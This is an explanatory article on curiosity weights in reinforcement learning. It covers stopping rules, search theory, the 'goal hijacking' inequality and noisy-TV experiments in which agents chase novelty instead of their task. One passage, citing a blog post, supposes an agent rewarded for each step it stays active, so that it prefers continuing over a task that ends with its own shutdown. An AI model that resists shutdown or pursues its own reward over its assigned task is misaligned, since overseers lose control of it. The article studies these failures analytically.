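# Curiosity as a tunable weight in an agent's choice to stop or continue, and how curiosity bonuses divert agents from their tasks

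## What a curiosity weight is and where it acts

A curiosity weight is a number that sets how much an artificial agent values novelty, or the chance to learn something, relative to progress on its assigned task. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Designers often add a small bonus to the reward when the program reaches a place it has not seen or meets an event it failed to predict, and the weight multiplies that bonus. The weight can also affect a single decision about whether to stop or continue. An agent that could finish now will explore for longer if its curiosity weight is higher. Curiosity bonuses help agents with tasks that give almost no feedback along the way, but they reward novelty whether or not it serves the task.

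### The terms, on one example

Suppose a maintenance firm sends a robot into an unfamiliar building to bring out a red toolbox. The robot is the *agent*, and the building and its contents are the *environment*. At each time step the robot observes something, takes an action and receives a number, the *reward*. The designers set the reward to 10 when the robot brings the toolbox out of the front door and 0 at every other step. The robot's *policy* is its rule for choosing actions, which can be stored in a lookup table or a neural network.

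Rewards arrive at different times, and the usual way to add them up is the *discounted return*. *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, 2022) defines it as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number below 1 that reduces each reward more the later it arrives. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and distant rewards count more as γ approaches 1. An *optimal policy* has the highest expected return, and there may be more than one.

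With γ = 0.9, a toolbox delivered immediately is worth 10, and the same toolbox delivered five steps later is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. The difference is the *cost of delay*. Some designers leave out discounting and subtract a fixed amount of reward at every step, which also penalizes delay.

### The summed reward

To make the robot curious, designers add a second term to its reward:

r = r_task + λ · r_curiosity

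The first term is the *task reward*, which is for the goal the designers assigned. Researchers usually call it extrinsic reward. The second term contains the *curiosity bonus*, which the agent's own learning system computes to reward novelty, surprise or learning. Researchers call this intrinsic reward or an exploration bonus. The number λ is the *curiosity weight*, also written as β, η or ω. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it with a time index because designers may reduce it as training goes on.

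The robot is at the front door, holding the toolbox, next to a room it has never entered. Entering the room takes one step and earns a bonus of 1. Delivering the toolbox now is worth 10. Entering the room first is worth λ (the weight times the bonus) plus 9 for delivering one step later.

- With λ = 0 novelty counts for nothing, and the robot delivers.
- With a small weight, say λ = 0.2, looking first comes to 9.2 and the robot still delivers. The weight matters only where a detour costs the task very little, as when two exits are equally near and one of them leads past unseen rooms.
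- With λ = 3 looking first comes to 12, so the robot goes in.

In this example the threshold is λ = 1, regardless of the number of unseen rooms. Above it, the robot does best by visiting every unseen room before it delivers, and in a building with endless new rooms it would never deliver.

Whether a weight is small or large depends on the task reward. If the reward for delivery were 100, the tipping point would move to λ = 10, and a weight of 3 would be harmless. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, warn that designers have to balance a bonus against both the size and the frequency of the task rewards.

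Caron and colleagues note that the same sum also comes from the constrained problem of earning as much task reward as possible while collecting at least a certain total of curiosity bonus. On that reading, λ is the amount of task reward the designers will give up for one more unit of curiosity bonus.

### Two places where the weight acts

At each step, the robot at the front door compares finishing with looking further. The rule it uses to choose between them is called a *stopping rule*. The curiosity weight λ enters this comparison directly, so setting it to zero changes the robot's next choice.

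The weight can also be part of the reward used for training. In Q-learning, a standard method, the learner estimates the return that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves its estimate for the action it took towards the reward it just received plus the discounted value of the best action available next. If the reward includes λ times a bonus for unseen rooms, the estimates rise for doors that lead to unseen rooms and for the corridors that lead to those doors. The policy follows these estimates, so the bonus still affects the trained robot's behaviour, even though its software may no longer contain λ. Removing the bonus from the training code afterwards doesn't change a robot already in use.

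Designers accept this because some task rewards come too rarely to learn from. Suppose reaching the toolbox takes ten correct turns in a row, with four options at each. A robot that wanders at random gets there about once in a million attempts. Every other attempt returns zero, so the robot can't tell nine correct turns from none. Q-learning's guarantee of finding the best policy assumes that the learner tries every action in every situation repeatedly, and Yuan points out that many algorithms explore too little for that and settle early on a mediocre policy. A bonus for each new room gives the learner a reward to learn from long before it finds the toolbox.

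People's curiosity often behaves differently from such a bonus. In *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022) survey research on *specific curiosity*, the desire for one particular piece of information. One property they list is that it ends when satisfied. A robot with specific curiosity about where the toolbox is would have no reason to keep looking once it held the toolbox. A bonus for new rooms has no built-in end point, so the robot will stop only because delay reduces its reward or because the bonus runs out.

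### What the bonus measures

The formula doesn't specify how to measure curiosity. The simplest measure uses *visit counts*: the learning system keeps a tally N for each room and adds a bonus that falls as N rises, such as 1/N or 1/√N. A tally is useless when camera images hardly ever repeat, so designers use a "pseudo-count" instead. They infer it from how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after the predictor is trained on that observation again.

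A *prediction error* bonus requires a model of the environment. The robot's model forecasts what the camera will show behind a door, and the bonus is the gap between that forecast and what the camera then shows. Artificial curiosity began in this form. Schmidhuber (2010) dates his first agent with a reward proportional to its model's errors to 1990. The scheme produces a kind of boredom, because as the model learns a place, its errors there shrink, the bonus shrinks with them, and the controller moves on to something the model predicts badly.

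Rewarding prediction error also has a flaw. Some things, such as a television showing random images, are inherently unpredictable, so the agent keeps making errors and keeps receiving the bonus. *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) proposes rewarding *learning progress* instead, the rate at which the prediction error is falling. Pure noise offers no lasting progress, and neither does anything the model already predicts well. In this design, a second module estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and the bonus is the change in that estimate after each new observation. Schmidhuber adds this bonus to the external reward without scaling it, which amounts to λ = 1.

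*Information gain* is the expected reduction in the agent's uncertainty from an observation. The standard measure of uncertainty is entropy, which is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. If the robot gives even odds that a corridor connects to the east wing, its entropy is one bit. Walking the corridor once provides that bit of information, and walking it again provides none. Caron and colleagues separate uncertainty caused by a lack of data from randomness in the environment that no amount of data will remove. They prove that bonuses based on information gain converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain how its environment works.

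### Information and its value

None of the four measures depends on the task. The robot would earn the same bonus for mapping an empty attic as for mapping the storeroom where the toolbox probably is. *Value of information*, by contrast, is the expected improvement in later decisions about the goal, before subtracting the resources used to get the information.

Lidayan and colleagues define the value of the information an agent has gathered as how much more return an ideal agent can expect from its current position, given everything it has observed, than it could expect from the same position with only its initial beliefs. By this definition, hours of watching television may teach an agent a great deal and still have zero value. Searching one section of a maze and finding nothing has positive value because it leaves less of the maze to search.

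An agent that acted on the value of information would need no curiosity bonus. Lidayan and colleagues illustrate this with a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a guaranteed reward of 21. It can also move to a nearby bush, which reduces its reward by 5, and one time in ten the bush is the better food. If the discount factor γ is high enough, the caterpillar should go and look, because a good bush would feed it for a long time and a bad one would only waste the trip. If γ is low, it should stay and eat, and it may never find out that the bush was better. So even ideal exploration sometimes leaves the agent ignorant of the best policy. To make this choice, the caterpillar has to account for its own future learning when it plans. Commonly used algorithms do not account for the value of information at all, and a curiosity bonus is a substitute that takes less computation.

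The substitute bonus can favour variety over evidence, as an example in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) shows. A machine has an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then leaves a display dark, while the other keeps the display flashing random digits and colours. The agent already knows the rule that generates the flashes, so it has nothing to learn from them. Viteri and colleagues prove that under a particular count-based bonus, summed over 64 steps or more, every optimal policy chooses the flashing display. The same holds for a bonus for surprise at any discount factor below 1. Neither result depends on whether knowing about the alarm would be useful.

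A measure of curiosity can also include usefulness. *A rational analysis of curiosity* (Dubey and Griffiths, 2017), a theory of human curiosity, sets curiosity about an item equal to p · e^(−h), where p is the probability of needing the item later and h is the number of past exposures to it. If every item is equally likely to be needed, curiosity is greatest for the least familiar one, as with a novelty bonus. If familiar items are more likely to come up again, so that p rises in proportion to h, curiosity peaks at moderate familiarity. On this account, a plain novelty bonus misdirects the learner in the second case.

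### Three kinds of diversion

A bonus that rewards something the task does not need can divert an agent from the task in more than one way, and the remedies differ.

*Slower learning* means that the agent solves the task late because it spent part of its training on novelty. A robot that inspects cupboards for its first two hundred practice runs, and then learns the way to the toolbox, has lost only time. Caron and colleagues describe a wasteful version of this, in which an agent keeps returning to places it already understands because random events there still trigger the bonus.

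A *changed optimum* is a fault in the reward. The policy that maximizes the summed reward is not the best one for the task, so a better learner will only find the wrong policy more reliably. For the robot with λ = 3, touring the building is the best policy under the reward its designers specified. Whether the fault persists can depend on how visits are counted. If the count carries over from one run to the next, the rooms lose their novelty, the bonus fades, and the only harm is slower learning. If the count restarts with every run, the tour earns the bonus again each time.

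Lidayan and colleagues state that policies which maximise a summed reward are in general not optimal for the original task. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) proves an exception for a task in which the agent must reproduce a dictated sequence of symbols. Each further correct symbol can add to the bonus and never reduces it, so the bonus doesn't conflict with the task. When every correct symbol earns a task reward, no value of λ changes which policies are best. When the reward comes only at the end, this still holds if the discount factor is close enough to 1.

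A *lasting drive* is a trained agent's tendency to keep seeking novelty for its own sake after the bonus is gone. (Whether an AI needs such a drive is disputed.) It can follow from a changed optimum, since a robot that learned to tour buildings may keep touring them after the bonus is removed. Opening doors while the toolbox is still missing doesn't show that a robot has this drive, because a robot trained on task reward alone would learn to do the same if searching had helped it earn that reward. Exploration is better evidence when it has a downside and cannot help with the task, as when the robot is at the front door and already holding the toolbox.

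## A search with a cost for every look

At the front door the robot already had the toolbox, so looking further could earn it only the bonus. More often an agent has something acceptable and might find something better, like a buyer who has one quote and could ask for another, or a language-model agent that can answer now or run one more search. A small version of this choice can be solved by hand, and the solution gives the exact curiosity weight at which the agent never stops.

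The model combines three standard parts: a stopping rule from the economics of search, the value of a look from decision analysis, and the curiosity term from the summed reward.

### When one more look pays

An agent draws offers one at a time. Each offer is a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Each draw costs c, and the agent keeps the best offer so far, b. It can stop at any point and collect b.

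Suppose the agent considers exactly one more draw. If the new offer is below b, the agent still has b and has lost only the fee. The new offer beats b with probability 1 − b, and when it does, the average improvement is half the remaining distance to 1, or (1 − b)/2. The expected gain is the product of the two, (1 − b)²/2, so the agent should continue when

(1 − b)²/2 > c

and stop once b reaches the threshold

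b* = 1 − √(2c).

With a fee of c = 0.02 per draw, the threshold is 0.80. An agent holding 0.5 expects to gain 0.125 from another draw, about six times the fee, while an agent holding 0.9 expects to gain 0.005, a quarter of the fee.

One draw in five exceeds 0.80, so the search takes five draws on average and costs 0.10 in fees. The accepted offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.80 and 1, so it averages 0.90. That leaves 0.80 after fees, which equals the threshold b* because an agent holding exactly b* is indifferent between keeping it and starting the search afresh.

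The quantity (1 − b)²/2 is the value of information for one draw. Howard set out the general idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He objected that Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities, so financial ruin and an unusual supper are equally informative if they are equally likely. He proposed calculating how much more a decision maker could expect to earn if a clairvoyant revealed an unknown quantity before the decision. That amount is the most anyone should pay for an experiment on that quantity.

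Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. It knows only that its own cost is between 0 and 1 and that the lowest rival bid is between 0 and 2. The best bid is 1.25, with an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own cost in advance would add only 1/96 to that profit, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96, doubling it. The rival bid's range is only twice as wide, but knowing it is far more useful because it determines whether the company wins the contract. Learning both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate values.

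Every draw in the search for offers gives the same amount of Shannon information, but the value of a draw to the agent falls as its offer in hand improves, from 0.5 with no offer to 0.02 with an offer at the threshold.

### Sources that differ

Economists already knew the threshold rule for identical draws when Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, extended it to sources that differ. His searcher faces closed boxes, each with its own fee, delay and range of possible prizes. Each box has a *reservation price*, the prize in hand at which the searcher is indifferent between opening the box and leaving it closed. The best policy is to always open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and to stop when the best prize found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box. For identical boxes with uniform prizes and no discounting, the reservation price is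 the b* above.

It can be best to start a search with the option that is worth less on its own. In Weitzman's example, a firm needs one of two technologies. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period, and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone 19.7. The firm should start with omega, which has a reservation price of about 58 against 56 for alpha, because a success there would end the search at a high value. Starting with omega is worth 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha.

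In this example, a small curiosity bonus would make the firm search in the wrong order. A bonus of just over 1.2 for investigating alpha, less than a tenth of alpha's cost, would raise alpha's reservation price above omega's. The mistake would cost the firm only about 0.4, but it shows that a curiosity weight can change where an agent looks first as well as how long it looks.

*Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023), a survey of work that followed Weitzman's, describes an argument by Kleinberg and colleagues for an upper bound on what any search can earn. They cap each prize at its box's reservation price and imagine that opening boxes is free. No policy in the original problem can earn more on average than the best of these capped prizes. In the uniform search the cap is 0.80, so no way of drawing offers can average more than 0.80 after fees.

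### Adding the curiosity term

Now let each draw also earn a curiosity bonus n. The weighted bonus λn offsets part of the fee. The agent continues when (1 − b)²/2 exceeds c − λn, and its threshold becomes

b* = 1 − √(2(c − λn)).

Weitzman's framework can include this term. He notes in a footnote that the mathematics allows a search cost to be negative, which makes it a gain from searching.

For now the bonus stays the same on every draw. A prediction-error bonus would behave roughly like this, because random offers never become predictable. With c = 0.02 the results are:

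| Weighted bonus λn | Threshold b* | Expected draws | Average accepted offer | Average fees | Offer minus fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.015 | 0.90 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| 0.0195 | 0.968 | about 32 | 0.984 | 0.63 | about 0.35 |
| 0.02 | none | no limit | none | no limit | none |

The last column is the task return, which leaves out the bonus. A weighted bonus of 0.005, a quarter of the fee, lowers the task return by only about 0.002. Raising the weighted bonus from 0.015 to 0.0195 lowers the return by 0.40, and at about 0.0198 the agent would do as well by never searching. A designer who raised the weight gradually would see almost no harm until shortly before the return dropped sharply.

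The agent's summed reward doesn't show that task performance has dropped. By the same indifference argument as before, the expected summed return equals the threshold, so it rises from 0.80 to 0.968 while the task return falls to 0.35. The bonus has changed the optimal policy, and the agent is following the new one exactly.

At λn = 0.02 the bonus cancels the fee. Another draw has some expected gain whenever b is below 1, and the agent will never draw exactly 1, so it never stops and never collects an offer. Even the summed reward would be higher if it stopped at 0.99, and higher still at 0.999, so no policy is best. Above 0.02 every draw makes a profit by itself, and the bonus from endless drawing grows without limit. Weitzman's proof has a matching condition, guaranteeing a reservation price only if searching has a positive cost or delay reduces the value of the prize.

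### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The derivation compared stopping now with drawing once and then stopping. It left out longer plans, and in some problems two or three more draws are worth their cost when one is not. The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* gives a condition under which longer plans make no difference. A problem is *monotone* if, once the one-step comparison favours stopping, it favours stopping at every later stage, whatever the agent observes.

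The search for offers meets this condition, since b never falls and the net fee stays the same. Suppose the agent holds 0.85 and could make at most two more draws. After the first it would hold at least 0.85, so it would decline the second. The option of a second draw adds no value, so the one-step comparison is enough to decide whether to stop. The same reasoning extends to any finite number of draws. For a search with no limit, the argument also requires that imposing a very distant limit would hardly change the search's value. The chapter checks this for the same search, which it presents as the sale of an asset.

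The argument depends on the agent keeping its best offer. If each offer lapsed when the agent drew again, an agent using the one-step comparison would accept anything above 0.48, the average offer minus the fee, and would net about 0.70. The chapter shows that the best policy, even when offers lapse, is still to wait for an offer above 0.80. An agent that does this always takes its best offer so far, so it never needs an earlier one.

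A growing bonus can also break the condition. An agent might hold 0.85 and receive no bonus on the next draw but 0.10 on the one after. The next draw has an expected gain of 0.011 and costs 0.02, so the one-step comparison favours stopping. But making both draws costs 0.04 and earns at least 0.10.

### Novelty that fades

Now suppose λn is 0.1/k on the kth draw, as with the 1/N visit-count bonus. The first draw earns 0.10, five times the fee, and the fifth earns 0.02, equal to the fee. The net fee is zero or negative through the fifth draw, so the agent always makes five draws, even if the first offer is 0.99.

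The sixth draw has a net fee of about 0.0033, which gives a threshold of 0.92. The threshold falls to 0.86 for the tenth draw and 0.83 for the twentieth, and continues towards 0.80. Looking one step ahead is still enough, because the net fee only rises and the best offer never falls.

On average, this agent makes about eight draws and nets about 0.77 after fees, 0.03 less than the agent with no bonus. A constant bonus one-fifth the size of this agent's initial weighted bonus would keep an agent drawing forever. Whether the bonus fades therefore matters more here than its initial size.

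### Discounting in place of a fee

The cost of delay can also come from a discount factor γ. Suppose an agent has reached its goal and can take a reward R, which ends the task. It could instead explore for T steps, earning λn at each, and then take R. The detour is worth

λn(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀR.

The sum in brackets equals (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ). Subtracting R, the value of stopping now, leaves

(1 − γᵀ) × [λn/(1 − γ) − R].

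The first factor is positive for every T, so the sign depends only on the second. Exploring pays only if

λn > (1 − γ)R.

The right-hand side is the loss from receiving R one step later. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it is 0.01. The number of steps spent exploring doesn't affect whether exploring raises or lowers the agent's total, only by how much. At λn = 0.012, exploring for one step brings the total to 1.002, a hundred steps bring it to 1.127, and exploring forever brings it to 1.2, so the agent never takes the reward. At λn = 0.008, the totals are 0.998, 0.873 and 0.8, so it takes the reward immediately. This is why the robot's threshold at the front door was the same for any number of unseen rooms.

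Weitzman derives an expression of the same form for an old puzzle about a gold-mining machine. Each mine holds an amount G of gold, and the machine breaks down for good with probability q after digging it out. The best order is to work the mines from highest G/q to lowest. Replacing G with λn and q with 1 − γ gives λn/(1 − γ), the value of exploring forever.

Weitzman's formula gives the effect of discounting on the search for offers. Suppose draws are free, γ is 0.99 and each offer arrives one step after the agent asks for it. The threshold is 0.868 without a bonus and 0.909 with λn = 0.005. At λn = 0.01 it reaches 1, so again the agent never stops.

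*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* describes a burglar who, like the curious agent, faces the same odds each time, but who eventually stops. If he escapes with probability 0.9, takes 1 on average per burglary and loses everything when caught, he should retire once he has 9, because each success increases what he stands to lose. The curious agent keeps every bonus it has received and risks only a delay to R, so its situation at step 1,000 is the same as at step 1.

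### The goal-hijacking inequality

*Goal Hijacking*, a blog post about curiosity bonuses, makes a similar comparison between two policies from the start of a task. One reaches the goal after T steps and ends the episode. The other finds an endless supply of novelty and never reaches the goal. The post defines goal hijacking as the case in which the second policy has the higher summed return, so a rational agent chooses it.

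If both policies earn λn at every step before the goal, the inequality is

λn/(1 − γ) > γᵀR + λn(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

Both policies earn the same bonuses for the first T steps. Removing these from both sides leaves γᵀλn/(1 − γ) > γᵀR, which simplifies to the earlier condition λn > (1 − γ)R and again does not depend on distance.

The post, however, lists a distant and heavily discounted goal as a source of the danger, which is right when the route to the goal earns less novelty than the alternative. If the agent knows the route so well that it earns no bonus there, hijacking requires only λn > (1 − γ)γᵀR. For a goal 100 steps away, with γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the threshold for λn falls from 0.01 to about 0.0037.

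The post also points out that the total bonus can never exceed the largest weighted bonus per step divided by 1 − γ, so designers could in principle set R high enough to outweigh it. With γ = 0.99, a reward within reach must be worth more than 100 times the largest weighted bonus. With γ = 0.999, the threshold rises to 1,000 times, so a more patient agent needs a larger task reward or a smaller weight. The inequality doesn't depend on novelty, and the post applies it to an agent that receives a bonus for every step it remains active and whose task ends with its own shutdown.

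One remedy the post suggests is a bonus that declines with visits to each state, so that the total remains finite. A finite total isn't necessary. The sum of 0.1/k grows without limit, yet an agent that earns 0.1/k on its kth step of exploring will take R = 1 after nine steps, because the tenth bonus only matches the 0.01 cost of waiting. Nor is a declining bonus always sufficient. The post's own example is a vast world with new states always available, and each of them pays the full first-visit bonus. The bonus has to decline with total exploration, or the world has to run out of new states. (Designers can also structure a bonus so that it leaves the best policy unchanged.)

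### When a positive weight helps

In every case so far, the agent knew the value of another look, and a positive weight could only lower its task return. A positive weight is useful when the agent underestimates that value.

Suppose an agent estimates the expected gain from another look at only a tenth of its true value, perhaps because it has hardly ever seen a high offer. With a fee of 0.02 per look, it accepts any offer above 0.37 and nets about 0.65 on average. A weighted bonus of 0.018 cuts the net fee to 0.002, a tenth of the real one, which offsets the underestimate. The agent's threshold rises to 0.80, and so does its average net return. If the agent's estimates were already accurate, the same bonus would raise its threshold from 0.80 to 0.94 and reduce its net return from 0.80 to about 0.65. The weight should therefore shrink as the agent's estimates improve.

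An agent can also underestimate the value of information by planning too few steps ahead. *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* has an example in which a statistician estimates the average rate of a random event, pays a fee of one millionth per observation, and at the end loses the square of the estimation error. With the example's starting beliefs, a single observation would reduce the expected loss by slightly less than the fee, so a statistician who plans one observation ahead would stop, as would one who plans two ahead. The best choice is still to take the first observation, because a plan to observe once and then, if the result warrants it, continue to about the 41st observation reduces the expected loss by more than the expected fees. A bonus of 1 per cent of the fee would be enough to make the one-step planner take the first observation.

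People may rely on curiosity in a similar way. Dubey and Griffiths tested their theory on 298 participants, who could reveal the answers to trivia questions by waiting ten seconds for each, and then took a short paid quiz. One group's quiz favoured questions they had felt confident about, while the other group's drew questions at random. Dubey and Griffiths report that the relationship between curiosity and confidence differed between the groups, as they had predicted from the usefulness of the answers. Hsiung (2023), in *Motivational States Shape the Process of Information Seeking*, found that people who paid for each piece of evidence weighed what they had gathered against the cost so far, rather than calculating expected values. Higher stakes made them gather more evidence but did not bring them closer to the best strategy.

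In the extreme case, an agent assigns no value to information, which Lidayan and colleagues say is true of commonly used learning algorithms. A constant bonus can't fix this agent's stopping rule, because it never draws if λn is below the fee and never stops if λn is above it. The fading bonus of 0.1/k still gives it a sensible search. It draws four times and nets 0.72 of the 0.80 available, or, if it breaks the tie at the fifth draw by drawing, five times and nets 0.73.

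## A television that shows random images

In the search for offers, a fading bonus let the agent stop, but a constant bonus could keep it drawing offers forever. A prediction-error bonus fades if the agent's model can learn to predict what comes next, but it persists when the agent watches a television that shows random images. Since 2018, researchers have put such televisions into mazes and video games to see how much they distract agents, and have tried several ways to prevent the distraction.

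### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, introduced a design that many of these experiments use as a starting point or a baseline. They wanted to avoid paying a bonus for errors in predicting raw images. An agent watching leaves move in a breeze could never predict where each leaf would be, so such a bonus would keep it watching leaves that have no effect on it. Their Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM) works on a compressed description of the image instead:

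1. An encoder network converts each camera image into a list of numbers, called *features*.
2. An *inverse model* receives the features of two successive images and guesses which action the agent took between them. Its mistakes train the encoder as well, so the features come to hold whatever helps to identify the agent's actions. The motion of the leaves doesn't help, and nothing in the training preserves it.
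3. A *forward model* receives the current features and the chosen action, and predicts the next features.
4. The bonus is the squared distance between the predicted and the actual features, multiplied by η/2.

If the forward model predicts (0.2, 0.9) and the next image gives (0.2, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.16 and the bonus is 0.08η. The scaling factor η acts as the curiosity weight. A separate policy network learns from the sum of this bonus and the task reward.

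Pathak and colleagues tested the module in a nine-room map from the game *Doom*, where the agent earned 1 for finding a vest and 0 otherwise. When it started 270 steps from the vest, the agent succeeded every time with the module and never without a bonus. From 350 steps away, the agent with the module reached a perfect score in 66 per cent of runs, apparently two out of three. The agent without a bonus never succeeded from there, and neither did a version that predicted pixels. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent trained on the bonus alone crossed more than 30 per cent of the first level. It got no further because of a pit that takes 15 to 20 exact key presses to jump.

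They had already tested the agent with noise by replacing 40 per cent of its view with random dots. The agent with the module still achieved a perfect score, while the pixel version struggled. But the dots changed regardless of what the agent did.

### Surprise that never fades

If the agent has a remote control that changes the picture, a new picture is good evidence that the agent pressed the button. The inverse model can use that evidence, so training keeps the screen in the features. The forward model cannot predict the next random picture, so the agent gets a bonus for every press.

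More data doesn't stop the agent from seeking out randomness. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) define the bonus as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. They point out that even a perfect model would leave an average bonus equal to the entropy of the outcome, so the agent seeks out the events with the highest entropy. The same effect occurs without true randomness when the model is too simple for its environment or the agent can't see everything relevant.

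In a small example, a screen shows 1 or 0 at the flip of a fair coin each time the agent looks, and a room next door always shows 1. The agent's model starts by predicting 0.5 in both places. After n visits to a place, it predicts (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2), a standard estimate of a probability from counts. The bonus is the absolute difference between the prediction and the number the agent sees.

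In the room, the prediction error after n visits is 1/(n + 2), which shrinks with every visit. At the screen, a prediction of p is off by 1 − p half the time and by p the other half, so the average error is 0.5 for any p. Learning progress is how much one more visit lowers the expected error. It is 1/(n + 2) − 1/(n + 3) in the room and zero at the screen.

| Visits so far | Prediction error, room | Prediction error, screen | Learning progress, room | Learning progress, screen |
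|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.5 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0 |

When the curiosity bonus is based on prediction error, the screen gives a bonus 1.5 times as large as the room's after one visit to each, and 51 times as large after 100 visits to each. With a curiosity weight of 0.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per step for delaying the task, the room's weighted bonus no longer outweighs the penalty after nine visits, but the screen's bonus outweighs it no matter how many times the agent visits.

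### What happened in the maze

Burda and colleagues built the television into a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Agents that learned from this reward alone never found the goal, while agents with a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

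One version of the bonus used the features of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, and the other used the output of a fixed network with random weights. Burda and colleagues then added a television and an action that changed its channel, and trained again with each version.

They write that the television "drastically slows down learning", but some agents, given enough time, still learned to collect the task reward consistently. They present the result as learning curves and give no success rates. In the successful runs, the television only slowed learning. In the others, it's unclear whether more training would have been enough or whether watching the screen had become more rewarding than the task. Even with the television, agents with the bonus sometimes solved a maze that agents without one had always failed to solve.

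Later papers describe the result in stronger terms than Burda and colleagues do. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018) write that the agent "learns to switch channels forever".

Time spent at a source of noise is also a poor guide to how much the task suffers. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) describes a four-room maze in which one room adds a random number to the agent's observations. An agent using random network distillation, a bonus for failing to imitate the output of a fixed random network, spent two to four times as long in the noisy room as a goal-conditioned agent without that bonus. With the noise present, its success rate fell by about 11 per cent, compared with about 8 per cent for the other agent.

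The attraction is harder to escape when the agent carries the television and can watch at any moment, as in a maze from *Beyond Surprise* (2023). Only one of the curiosity methods compared there did better than an agent with no bonus, scoring 0.9 against 0.85. That method combined random network distillation with a memory of earlier surprises, but it still gave its highest bonuses for watching the television.

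### Paying for distance instead of surprise

Instead of rewarding surprise, Savinov and colleagues give their agent a bonus only for observations that take several steps to reach from anything in its memory. Changing the channel takes one step, so the new picture is only one step away from the old one, however different it looks.

A network learns to estimate how far apart two observations are by training on pairs of images from the agent's own experience. It outputs a value near 1 if the images are within a few steps of each other, and near 0 if they are far apart. The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 past observations. At each step the network compares the current observation with every one in memory, and the 90th percentile of its outputs is the similarity score C. The bonus is α(β − C), where α is the curiosity weight and β is the score above which the bonus turns negative. The agent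 adds the observation to its memory if the bonus is high enough, and clears the memory at the end of the episode.

They tested the method in randomly generated 3D mazes where the agent earned a reward of 10 each time it reached a distant goal and then restarted elsewhere. The standard set of actions included firing a gun, which unintentionally acted as a kind of television. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module learned to fire until they ran out of ammunition. With no task reward, these agents covered less than half as much of the maze as agents acting at random. Removing the gun hardly helped. The agents then lingered close to walls with varied textures, probably because a small movement there changes the view a great deal.

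In further tests Savinov and colleagues covered the lower right quarter of the agent's view with a television. The average task rewards over 30 runs in the mazes with distant goals were:

| Bonus | No television | 30 pictures, changed by an action | Noise at every step | Noise, changed by an action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 11.2 | 4.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
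| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 7.4 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Reachability, network trained alongside the policy | 40.5 | 16.8 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| New grid cells, from true coordinates | 54.3 | 36.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

The Intrinsic Curiosity Module earned slightly more reward than no bonus when there was no television, but less in every version of the test that had one. The reachability bonus still outperformed both with a television, but by a much smaller margin. In the last column, its better version earned less than a third of its original reward.

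The bonus in the bottom row rewards the agent for each new square of floor it reaches, calculated from its coordinates, so no picture can increase it. Agents with this bonus still lost about a third of their task reward. Some of the damage must therefore come from the obstructed view, because partly noisy images are harder for the policy to learn from. Agents with the reachability bonus lost a larger share. They may have watched the screen, or the noise may have made the network worse at judging distances, but the scores don't show which explanation is right.

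The method also depends on where the distance network is trained. When Savinov and colleagues trained it in a single room with fixed textures and then used it in the mazes, the task reward dropped to 0.8, below the 8.6 that agents earned with no bonus. And because the agent clears its memory every episode, it earns the bonus again for rooms it visited in earlier episodes.

### Separating noise from ignorance

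Another approach keeps the prediction-error bonus but subtracts the part of the error that learning cannot remove. *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) uses a network that predicts both the next observation and its variance, which is how widely the outcome is likely to scatter around the prediction. The bonus is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of the predicted variance. At the coin-flip screen, a prediction of 0.5 always has a squared error of 0.25, and the coin's variance is also 0.25, so with a multiple of 1 the bonus is zero.

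The network has to learn the variance from experience. Training divides each squared error by the predicted variance, so errors count less where the predicted variance is high. A penalty on high variance keeps the network from predicting it everywhere.

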